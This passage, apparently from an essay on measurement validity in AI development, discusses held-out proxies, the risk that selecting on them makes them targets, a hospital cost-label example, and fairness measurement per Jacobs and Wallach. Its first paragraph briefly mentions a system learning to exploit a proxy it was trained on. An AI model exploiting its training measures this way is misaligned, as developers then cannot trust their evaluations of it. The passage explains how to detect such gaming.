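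The second measurement is also more informative if nobody has optimised the system for it. A mediocre proxy that played no part in training can be a better guide to the finished system than a good proxy that the system has learned to exploit. This advantage disappears if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on the second measurement, because that measurement then becomes part of the target. They can delay this by using some measurements only occasionally and replacing them over time.

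Developers can stop checking when another measurement is unlikely to change what they do. For example, a hospital does not need a perfect definition of health to see that cost is the wrong label if laboratory results, diagnoses and blood pressure all provide evidence against it.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over how to measure fairness are really disputes about what fairness means, and that people should debate them openly as questions of values. Disagreements about the insulin agent also involve values, because data alone can't establish how much a lower risk is worth to patients.
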